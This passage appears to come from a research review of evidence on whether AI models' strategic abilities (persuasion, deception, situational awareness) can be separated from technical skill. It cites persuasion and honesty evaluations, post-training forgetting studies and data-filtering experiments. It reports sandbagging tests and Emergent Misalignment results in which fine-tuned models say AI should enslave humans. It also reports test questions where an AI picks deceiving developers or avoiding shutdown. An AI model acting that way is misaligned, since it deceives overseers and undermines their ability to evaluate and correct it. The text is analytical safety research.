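Recruiting thousands of people is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another model as the audience. Shanghai AI Lab repeated its persuasion test with o4-mini in place of the human participants, using the same topics and initial opinions drawn from those people had given. The average success rate was 76% with o4-mini, compared with 51% with people.

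The models' ranking also changed. GPT-4o rose from eighth of the nine models with people to second with the AI audience, while o4-mini fell from fourth to eighth when it had to persuade a copy of itself. In another test, models tried to change o4-mini's vote on proposals from real American ballots.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, again used an AI audience to test ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It tested hacking in 32 environments from PACEbench, a set of attacks on realistic networks. It included no new tests of biology, chemistry or persuasion of people.

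| Models | Audience | Hacking test | Rank correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, July 2025 | People | CyBench | 0.73 |
| The same 9 | AI, same topics | CyBench | 0.34 |
| The same 9 | AI, ballot proposals | CyBench | 0.49 |
| 10, February 2026 | AI, attitude reversal | PACEbench | 0.19 |
| The same 10 | AI, voting | PACEbench | −0.04 |

The last two rows are only weak evidence that persuasion and technical ability have become less closely related. In the 2025 data, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.34 when only the audience changed, and the 2026 figures may be low for the same reason. Both 2026 figures also have margins of error wide enough to be compatible with a true correlation of 0.6.

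In the attitude test, every model succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time, so it is hard to tell good persuaders from excellent ones. The hacking scores are inconsistent. According to the report's text, no model got past a firewall, but its table gives three models points for doing so once. Removing those points does not change the ranking of the ten models.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much a persuader's score depends on its listener. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour. Its average change of opinion against eight persuaders fell from 3.3 points to 1.7. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first to seventh in the ranking of persuaders, while o4-mini rose from sixth to first. A ranking based on one AI listener may therefore reflect that listener's weaknesses more than the persuaders' skill.

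AI audiences are especially risky because they may share tendencies with the models they judge. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, so a chatbot playing a voter may be persuaded when a person would not be. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. If evaluators replaced the AI voter with a more capable one, the persuaders could appear to improve without having changed.

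AI judges can still be useful when researchers check them against people. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count factual claims, and its counts on a sample correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. However, counting claims is a much narrower task than reacting as a person would.

### When a refusal looks like a lack of skill

Accuracy scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers, so a model that declines a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. Refusals may have lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's score in hazardous chemistry. It scored 64.7%, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 72.3%, although it did better than the older model on BioLP-Bench and on graduate-level science questions. In another of the laboratory's tests, it refused 83% of unsafe chemistry requests.

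Claude 4 Sonnet has a large effect on this comparison. Across all nine models, the correlation between persuasion and hazardous chemistry is only 0.36, but excluding Claude 4 Sonnet raises it to 0.75. Someone who saw only the lower number might conclude that the two abilities are nearly separate.

Refusals can distort persuasion scores too. GPT-5.2 came second of ten on PACEbench but last in the voting test, where it succeeded 65% of the time. It may be a poor persuader, but Shanghai AI Lab notes that OpenAI prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and that hidden safeguards could affect results. A model under such a restriction might argue less persuasively without openly refusing. Leaving out GPT-5.2 changes the correlation between hacking and voting scores from −0.04 to 0.27.

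Hacking scores are open to the same doubt. Grok-4, xAI's flagship model at its release, solved only one of the 17 simplest PACEbench challenges. It may have lacked the skill, declined to attack or had trouble with the tools, and the score alone doesn't show which. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing refusal rates next to success rates and having people read a sample of the failed attempts.

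### What deception tests measure

Deception requires skill if someone is trying to detect it, but many tests only record whether a model makes a false statement. Shanghai AI Lab used one such test, MASK. A neutral question first establishes what the model treats as true. A second prompt then pressures the model to say something else, for example by giving it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the two answers match.

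The honesty score measures a model's propensity to deceive. A low score is not evidence that the model deceives well, because nobody has to believe its false statements. The scores are also almost unrelated to technical skill, with a rank correlation of 0.10 between honesty and CyBench scores across 21 model configurations. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved ten of the 40 hacking challenges and had an honesty score of 48%, while Claude 4 Sonnet solved nine and had an honesty score of 94%.

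False statements are not necessarily effective either. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive.

The laboratory's test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, comes closer to measuring a skill. Models answered 200 multiple-choice questions normally, then tried to hit eight target scores between 0% and 100%. To hit a low target, a model has to estimate how many questions it would get right and answer enough of them wrong. This requires some knowledge of its own abilities, which is part of situational awareness.

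When asked to hit a target below their normal score, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by 13 percentage points on average and the reasoning model QwQ-32B missed by 56. Models that were better at hacking were barely better at hitting the targets (rank correlation 0.12). But Claude 4 Sonnet, the most honest model on MASK, missed by 46 points, perhaps because it was unwilling to give wrong answers rather than unable to control its score. The test also used explicit instructions to underperform, so it does not measure whether a model would do so unprompted or could hide it from an evaluator.

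Small changes in training can substantially alter these outcomes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on ordinary instructions mixed with some incorrect medical advice. Even when the bad advice made up 1% of the mixture, dishonesty on one part of MASK rose by roughly 30 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and 24 in Seed-OSS-36B, compared with the original models. The models could hardly have learned much about people from so little medical text, so they probably became more willing to make false statements rather than more strategically competent.

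## Testing what models specialised by further training retain

Comparing a specialised model with the general model it was made from is a more direct test than comparing unrelated models. Researchers can often download both, and because the two share the same pretraining, differences between them come from the extra training. If a coding specialist keeps the general model's knowledge of people and institutions, a company that wants only a programmer also gets some strategic competence. If that knowledge disappears, strategic and technical competence are easier to separate than the correlations across models suggest.

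Most studies of specialised models measure general knowledge, common sense and instruction following. They rarely test strategic competence, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

### Counting losses and gains

Researchers ask a model the same questions before and after further training and compare its answers one by one. A model that loses 100 correct answers and gains 100 others has the same average score as before, so Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count losses and gains separately. Forgetting is the share of questions that the model answers correctly before the further training and wrongly after it. Backward transfer, or gain, is the share that goes from wrong to right.

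Suppose a general model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and a specialist made from it gets 700. The specialist could have lost 100 correct answers and gained none, or lost 160 and gained 60. In the second case, forgetting is 16% of all questions and the gain is 6%.

Guessing produces some of both. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from the *k* options. There are then *k* − 1 unlucky guesses for every lucky one, so a model with accuracy *a* has made lucky guesses on (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions. They estimate forgetting by chance as the share of lucky guesses before the training, multiplied by the share of wrong answers after it:

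chance forgetting = (1 − *a*_before)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*_after)

In the example this is 0.20/3 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points. The formula for chance gains has the same value, so the corrected figures are 14% forgetting and a 4% gain. With 100 losses and no gains, forgetting would fall from 10% to 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for that case, but this does not follow from its formula.)

The share of questions a model knew is its accuracy with lucky guesses removed. If accuracy is *a* and each question has *k* answer options, this share is (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1), which gives 73% before the training and 60% after it. Because a model can forget only what it knew, forgetting 14% of all the questions means losing about 19% of what it knew before the training.

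The correction is probably too small. It treats the questions on which a model guessed as no harder than the rest, but a model that guessed on a question once will usually have to guess on it again. For example, a model that scores 80% twice, with no change in its knowledge, guesses on 26.7% of the questions. A quarter of those guesses are right the first time, and if the guesses are independent, three-quarters of the lucky ones are wrong the second time. The model therefore appears to have forgotten 5% of the questions, and the formula removes only 1.3 of those 5 percentage points.

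Real models often repeat the same guess, which makes this error smaller. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that hardly differed from the model it was trained from, showed forgetting of 1.3% and a gain of 1.4% after correction. Small losses with equally small gains are therefore best treated as noise.

A short test can detect only a large loss. If *F* is forgetting, *B* is the gain and *N* is the number of questions, the standard error of the net change is √((*F* + *B* − (*B* − *F*)²)/*N*). In the example, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 questions and 6 points with 250.

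The last step is to ask again with a different prompt, because a model may still have knowledge that it no longer gives in the expected form. When Harmon and colleagues tested models specialised for coding in a chat format without examples, the losses looked large. A coding model asked who was president of the United States might add program code to its reply, and the scoring program often had trouble finding the answer. Much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. Evaluators judging whether a model could be dangerous should count knowledge that can be recovered this way as retained.

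### What coding and mathematics specialists keep

Alibaba's Qwen team made Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math by further pretraining its general Qwen2.5 models on code and mathematics. Harmon and colleagues compared these specialised models with the general models they were made from, using questions from public tests and prompts with worked examples. The table shows corrected losses and gains as percentages of the questions in each group.

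| Subject group | Coder, 7B: lost / gained | Coder, 32B: lost / gained | Math, 7B: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 9.0 / 13.8 | 7.5 / 6.3 | 13.6 / 12.7 |
| Culture | 10.9 / 10.0 | 8.8 / 5.6 | 17.8 / 6.9 |
| Language | 8.4 / 7.6 | 7.4 / 7.8 | 11.3 / 6.1 |
| Liberal arts | 7.0 / 2.2 | 5.2 / 2.1 | 20.0 / 1.6 |
| General knowledge | 6.0 / 5.4 | 3.8 / 12.4 | 9.8 / 9.9 |
| Logic | 9.5 / 9.7 | 8.4 / 5.3 | 9.8 / 11.9 |
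| Mathematics | 7.4 / 3.2 | 7.8 / 3.4 | 7.5 / 4.3 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 / 2.8 | 5.7 / 2.4 | 14.4 / 3.2 |
| All groups | 7.6 / 6.2 | 6.4 / 5.1 | 12.9 / 6.3 |

The smaller coding model gained more correct answers to common-sense questions than it lost, and the other two models lost only slightly more than they gained. These questions cover everyday facts and physical situations, so they are a weak test of how well a model understands people.

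The culture group contains only questions about whether a statement about sport is plausible and which film to recommend, so it covers less than its name suggests. Both coding models lost some of these answers, but the general models lost more after ordinary training in following instructions (16.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 15.2% for the 32-billion one). Training on code therefore doesn't seem especially harmful to this kind of knowledge.

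The liberal arts group is more relevant to strategic competence, because its subjects include American foreign policy, security studies, sociology, psychology, management and public relations. The share of these questions that a model could answer without guessing fell from 74% to 68% for the smaller coding model, from 82% to 78% for the larger one, and from 74% to 50% for the mathematics model. These drops are bigger than the table's net losses because a model will still sometimes guess correctly on questions it can no longer answer. The coding models kept more than nine-tenths of their textbook knowledge of these subjects, and the mathematics model kept about two-thirds.

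The mathematics model also got slightly worse at the mathematics questions. Harmon and colleagues had the models answer most of these directly, without working through the problem, so the scores reflect little of a specialist's skill. Direct answers test factual recall more fairly, so the liberal arts loss is more credible.

Other losses are harder to interpret. OpenMath2, a mathematics specialist based on Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 65% to 26% on the liberal arts questions, but it also fell from 31% to 15% on mathematics. Training it on mathematics probably did not remove half its mathematical knowledge, so much of the decline may come from failing to answer in the required form. Some coding models trained in step-by-step reasoning similarly gave a number instead of the required letter, or put the answer inside a Python program.

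Further training can produce large technical gains without this loss. Qwen made QwQ-32B by training its general 32-billion-parameter model for reasoning. QwQ-32B correctly answered 22.5% of the mathematics questions where the general model had failed, and failed on 1.5% where the general model had been correct, both as shares of all the mathematics questions. It answered 86% of the liberal arts questions correctly, up from 82% for the general model.

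### Teaching the same mathematics in two ways

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the training method can matter. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. Two copies learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, but only one was also trained on the long reasoning behind those solutions. A third copy learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded its own attempts when the final answer was right.

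| Test | Before | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented information) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
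| Average of the four non-reasoning tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning produced the model that was best at mathematics and raised the non-reasoning average by 7.5 points. Both forms of imitation lowered that average sharply. They also reduced technical ability, lowering the score on a coding test from 29.7 to 21.9 and 23.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6.

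Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers itself, so training mostly strengthens ways of answering it already had. Imitation trains the model to reproduce another model's text, including many words it would rarely have generated on its own.

The test compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed these probabilities much less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly made connectives such as "but" and "so" more likely, while imitation also changed the probabilities of many words with no clear relevance to the task.

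The measurements inside the models support this explanation less well. On non-reasoning tests, internal activity shifted by 36.9 units after reinforcement learning, 38.2 after imitation with long reasoning and 113.7 after imitation without it. If these shifts caused the losses, the first two models should have scored about the same, but the model that imitated long reasoning had the lowest scores.

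The model probably lost some of the points because of the form of its answers. HaluEval questions call for a yes or a no, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 2.3%, so it probably gave mostly answers that the scoring program could not use. Huan and colleagues did not count how many answers the model recovered under another prompt, so the experiment is better evidence of changed behaviour than of lost knowledge.

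They also compared more than 20 existing reasoning models, using an index that divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its relative gain in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently did better. But the index can mislead when the mathematics gain is small. In the controlled experiment, the index was −41% for the model trained by imitation with long reasoning and −250% for the one trained by imitation without it, although the model trained without long reasoning lost less on the non-reasoning tests.

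Training a model to imitate another doesn't always cause this much forgetting. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B to imitate the answers of a stronger reasoning model. In the tests by Harmon and colleagues, it forgot 6.0% of all questions, compared with 5.4% for QwQ-32B, which was also trained from Qwen2.5-32B. So something besides the training method must affect how much a specialised model forgets.

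### Why legal, clinical and biology specialists differ

Studies from 2026 report losses ranging from almost nothing to more than a third of a model's average score. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) trained two models on about 24,000 questions and answers about German law. The larger model, Gemma 3 12B, improved by 40 percentage points on open questions about the civil code. Its score on MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, fell only from 71.6% to 71.0%.

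In *MemSFT*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses when they trained Qwen3 models on 500,000 biology examples, including tasks on DNA, RNA and protein sequences. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. The table shows their results for the 14-billion-parameter model.

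| Training | MATH-500 (mathematics) | IFEval (instructions) | MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | INCLUDE (regional knowledge in many languages) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 60.9 | 83.2 |
| Biology, full | 31.2 | 18.9 | 72.7 | 79.7 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| Biology, LoRA | 96.0 | 44.0 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 57.7 | 73.6 |
| Law, full | 67.5 | 70.1 | 83.0 | 81.6 | 62.6 | 73.0 |
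| Law, LoRA | 51.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 69.7 |

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Bashir and colleagues measured general ability only with multiple-choice questions, and multiple-choice scores also held up fairly well in Wang and colleagues' results. After LoRA training on law, C-Eval and INCLUDE barely changed while MATH-500 fell by 45 points, so an evaluator using only the first two would have missed the loss. But the same training lowered MMLU-Redux by 8.5 points, far more than any MMLU loss in the German study, so the choice of tests can't explain the whole disagreement.

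The training method affects how much a model retains, but LoRA does not reliably prevent losses. It prevented much of the loss in biology but caused slightly more than full fine-tuning in law. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They trained seven models on legal and medical material and tested them on 28 benchmarks. Under matched conditions, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7% of their original value, and preference optimisation by less than 3%.

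How much a model loses also depends on the content of its training data. Wang and colleagues attribute the severe biology losses partly to sequences that look nothing like ordinary language. When they mixed in an equal number of general instructions, LoRA still did some damage, but less. Harmon and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three reasoning models made from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained only on code forgot the answers to 17.7% of the questions, while the two trained on a broader mixture forgot 8.4% and 12.6%.

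General data did not help consistently in the study by Thede and colleagues. When they replaced their legal examples with the same amount of material from Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, some abilities declined less and others declined more. Legal text is already fairly close to ordinary language, so general examples may have had less damage to prevent than in biology.

Larger models do not reliably retain more of their general ability after further training. With full fine-tuning on biology, the average general score fell by 13.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 31.4 in the 14-billion model and 25.6 in the 32-billion model. With LoRA, the losses shrank as size increased, from 17.1 points to 9.6 and then 3.7. Thede and colleagues tested models with up to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of size.

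A developer can also partly undo the specialisation by merging the specialised model with its source, which means blending their weights. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models on German medical text, merged each with its source, and report no catastrophic forgetting on general tests. But when Harmon and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-Coder with its general source, the result was worse than the coder alone. They suspect that the two models' weights had moved too far apart, which would suggest that merging works best after a modest amount of extra training.

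*LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese legal models trained on a mixture containing 40% general text. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better on some general tests when they were trained on this mixture before fine-tuning than when they were fine-tuned directly. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because the study compares only its own versions of the models and does not report the original models' scores on those tests.

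These losses are avoidable in principle. Wang and colleagues propose leaving the general model's weights unchanged and training a separate model to supply specialised predictions when needed. Their combined system raised the biology score from 6.6 to 42.9 and kept the general average at 83.6. They were promoting this system as an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning, so they had little incentive to find the fine-tuning settings that lose the least general ability.

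### A coding specialist's answers about humans and AI

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a different kind of evidence about what a coding specialist retains. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asks for help and receives code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. They then asked the models about unrelated matters, such as their thoughts on humans and AI or what they would do as ruler of the world.

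In some answers, models wrote that AI should enslave humans or gave users dangerous advice. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for coding, gave misaligned answers less often.

The fine-tuning examples contained code and requests for code but no opinions about humanity, so the ideas in the answers must have come from earlier training. The code-specialised model still had them after training on a very large amount of code. This is good evidence that specialising in code did not erase what the model had learned about how people imagine AI, including the familiar character of the malicious machine.

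In a control experiment, GPT-4o did not develop the same hostility when it was trained on similar insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The effect seems to have depended on whether giving the code betrayed the user, which suggests that the model had learned something about the difference between intending to help and intending to deceive.

This is still weak evidence of strategic competence. A model can repeat a science-fiction cliché about enslaving humanity even if it couldn't work out a way to do it, and the experiment included no opponent to outwit. It mainly measured a change in propensity, like the one that followed a small amount of bad medical advice in Shanghai AI Lab's tests. The specialist model was also less narrow than its name suggests, because it began as a general model and the version in the experiment was trained to follow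 instructions after its training on code.

### The missing tests of strategic competence

A few questions in these studies come close to testing strategic competence. The collection used by Harmon and colleagues includes Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and a set of stories in which the model must work out where a character will look for an object, as in the example of Ben's keys. But the published averages combine Social IQa with tasks such as detecting translation errors, and the stories with logic puzzles. The coding models had little or no net loss in the language group, which includes Social IQa, but they could still have done worse on Social IQa itself.

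Thede and colleagues tested whether models stay consistent over several turns of conversation. After supervised fine-tuning on legal material, this ability fell by 16.6% in Llama models and 10.2% in Gemma models. Negotiators also need to stay consistent, because forgetting an earlier commitment would weaken them, but the test has no opponent with competing interests.

Law is partly a strategic subject. One stage of LegalOne's reinforcement learning, for example, rewards the model for predicting a court's decision from the facts of a case, which means anticipating what an institution will do. In Wang and colleagues' results, scores on legal tasks rose by 5 to 7 points while the mathematics score fell by 29 to 45. The results therefore show a partial separation between strategic and technical competence, in the opposite direction from an engineer who is a poor strategist. The legal models still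 solved more than half of the mathematics problems, and the researchers did not check whether a different prompt would let them solve the rest.

None of these studies compared models' persuasion, bargaining or ability to recognise a test before and after specialisation. Harmon and colleagues planned to release their models' individual answers, which would let others score the social questions separately without training new models. A stronger study would have Qwen2.5-Coder and the general model it was built from negotiate with the same human opponents, using versions with similar training in following instructions. If the coder did much worse, that would show that a model can lose strategic skill while gaining technical skill. It would not show that technical skill can develop without strategic knowledge, because both models had already learned about people in pretraining. Testing that would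 require removing the relevant data before training begins.

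## Testing whether one competence can be trained without the other

Researchers can test whether a model needs one body of knowledge to acquire another by removing text about the first before training begins. Correlations across released models can't show this because nearly all those models learned from similar text, whereas in an experiment researchers choose what differs between models.

### How a removal experiment works

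Researchers train two models with the same design on the same amount of text, but for one model they replace the text on one subject with more text on other subjects. They then test both models on the removed subject and on everything else. Any difference larger than the normal variation between training runs must come from the data.

If the second model does badly on the removed subject but as well as the first on the rest, training can produce the other abilities without knowledge of that subject. This result doesn't show that the reverse is possible. For example, a model that understands people but knows no chemistry is not evidence that another model could know chemistry without understanding people. If both scores fall, the abilities may be inseparable, or the filter may have removed too much useful text.

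Two further checks help explain a low score. Researchers can put the missing information in the prompt and see whether the model can use it. They can also fine-tune the model on a little of the removed text. If the ability returns almost immediately, the model probably had it all along.

Small models do little better than guessing on many exams, so researchers often measure loss instead, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that come next. To make loss easier to interpret, they convert it into training compute. If a model trained on filtered data predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a tenth of the compute, filtering has caused a tenfold slowdown.

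### Removing a field of technical knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to remove text about biology that could be misused. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist word list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

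The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The deficit largely remained after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text, so the knowledge seems to have been absent from the filtered models, not just hidden. But there was little knowledge to remove, because the researchers had trained the ordinary model only until it scored 50% on a four-option test, or about a third after correcting for lucky guesses.

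The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to reason about them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping their knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens, so an article about a novelist's illness could stay in the training text with only its medical words hidden. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on questions about biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

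For the largest model, filtering tokens caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine, compared with about 30-fold for filtering whole documents. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, even a large slowdown corresponds to a much smaller change in loss. If each doubling of compute lowered the loss by 3%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise the loss by about 48%.

Another approach keeps the text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved some of those parameters for biology. Text that a classifier labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For text that was clearly about something else, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training,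 they set the reserved parameters to zero. The model became worse at predicting biology text in general, and reaching a given level of general knowledge took 6% more compute.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a separate removable module for each of four fields, including cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between models trained on filtered text and ordinary models grew with size in the removed fields and stayed small in the others. Larger models evidently did not make up for the missing text by inferring its contents from the rest of their training data.

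Removing medicine does worsen a model's performance in neighbouring fields. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also removed medicine, but measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can reveal damage that exam scores miss. It compared filtering alone with filtering plus suppression, in which one training update every 50 steps worsens the model's predictions of medical text. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on exam answers in models with about 1 billion parameters.

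| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Either kind of filtering alone did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, and 2% to 4% as much to general subjects. The damage therefore seems to depend on how much a subject overlaps with the removed one. Strategic competence overlaps little with medicine, so these experiments suggest that a model can lose a technical field without becoming a worse strategist. None of them tested this directly, for example by having the models negotiate.

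### Removing code or mathematics

Code typically makes up 10% to 30% of pretraining text, so removing it is a much larger change. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, sorted a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven kinds of text. They then trained models without its computer programs or without its mathematics, and used more of the other kinds to keep the total the same. These are the average scores of their models with 5 billion parameters:

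| Tests | All data | Without code | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 35.4 | 23.1 | 34.1 |
| Mathematics | 45.1 | 46.6 | 26.7 |
| School science questions | 66.6 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| Everyday common sense | 68.9 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Academic knowledge | 46.6 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

Removing mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 41% and the programming score by only 4%, although scores in these two subjects tend to rise together across released models. Abilities can therefore correlate strongly even when training can largely separate them, which fits Burnham's "contingent" explanation better than his "deep" one.

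The model trained without code could still program a little, because the researchers removed only standalone programs and kept text that mixes code with explanations, such as worked problems in finance or science.

Several scores rose when code or mathematics was left out of the training data. Those models also trained on more text about everything else, which could explain the gains without code interfering with other abilities. Differences of a point or two could also be chance.

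Zhao and colleagues make a stronger claim, that training on code makes models worse at difficult mathematics. In their main comparison, the model trained with code scored 47% lower on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, than the one trained without it. But among the 5-billion-parameter models, the one trained with code did better on the same test (15.6 against 12.9). The evidence that programming and mathematics are separate competences is much stronger than the evidence that training one harms the other.

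The test closest to social knowledge was HellaSwag, in which a model predicts how an everyday scene is likely to continue. The score was 61.6 when the training data included everything, 62.8 without code and 63.0 without mathematics. A model apparently needs neither code nor mathematics in its training data to follow ordinary human activity, but predicting the next event in a scene is far easier than planning around an opponent.

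### A model trained only on text from before 1931

Training only on old text removes even more, because it leaves out all of modern computing. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text included books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases, so the model could still learn a lot about people and institutions. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of compute.

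The two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on knowledge, but about half of the overall gap disappeared when the researchers dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

In programming, talkie was far behind. With a few examples of Python in the prompt, it could write simple one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. It once changed a plus sign to a minus, turning a function that encoded a message into one that decoded it. Further training helped only a little. *talkie-1930-coder*, a version fine-tuned on 100,000 records of software agents at work, solved an average of 20 of 446 software engineering tasks.

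Talkie is a plausible example of a model that knows a good deal about people but has very little modern technical skill, but Levine and colleagues did not test it on persuasion or bargaining. The twins' training texts also differ in quality as well as era, because old books have to be scanned and scanning errors slow learning. In one experiment, models trained on conventional scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

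### The missing reverse experiment

A system with strong engineering skills but little understanding of people, institutions or itself would be the opposite of talkie, and more relevant to arguments about catastrophe. To find out whether training can produce one, researchers would have to remove text about those subjects from the training data, then test both competences. No such experiment appears to have been published.

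The closest study is *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), which varied what models read about AI. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

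Each test question described a situation and offered an AI system two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions on situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
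| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These percentages measure propensity, not competence. The researchers also gave the models personality questionnaires and common capability tests, but neither measures how well a model can work out that it is being evaluated or predict what its developers will do.

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is close to chance. The model trained without most discussion of AI was further from 50%, which suggests that it still had the competence to tell the two actions apart. The filter was designed to keep basic knowledge of AI, and the model may have learned the rest of what it needed from ordinary text about honesty and obedience.

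Tice and colleagues released their models, so others could give the filtered and ordinary versions the same questions about what they are, how developers train them and whether a prompt is a test. If the filtered model did much worse on these questions but equally well in mathematics and programming, that would show that situational awareness can be separated from technical competence, at least in a small model. Talkie would be another good subject because it was trained on text from before 1931, which cannot describe language models. But some later text got into its training data, and its chat version learned partly from conversations with Claude.

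Three other studies come close to testing this. *Social Priors* (2026) used four matched sets of documents, each with about 11 million words, that describe AI users differently. It examined how these descriptions affect a model's trust and cooperation, which are again propensities. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) disabled parts of trained models and measured the effect on social understanding, grammar and simple inference, but its listed tests include no mathematics or programming. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a late stage of training meant to add specialised knowledge to the OLMo 2 models, and found no meaningful change in their social reasoning. That suggests a developer can add some specialised knowledge without improving a model's social reasoning. However, these models had already learned about people, as had the specialists that keep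 most of their general knowledge.

### Systems that learn from one domain

Some AI systems have never processed any text about people. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences alone. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learned by predicting hidden ones.

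From this, the models learned to estimate how a mutation would affect a protein and which distant parts of the chain touch when it folds. For most types of protein, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations was 0.23 higher in the largest model than in the smallest. Greater size therefore improved a technical ability even though the models had no way of learning what a person is.

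Filtering the training data could also remove part of this skill from the protein models. Models trained without one broad class of proteins gained only 36% as much from being larger as ordinary models did when predicting mutations in that class, but 99% as much when predicting mutations in other proteins.

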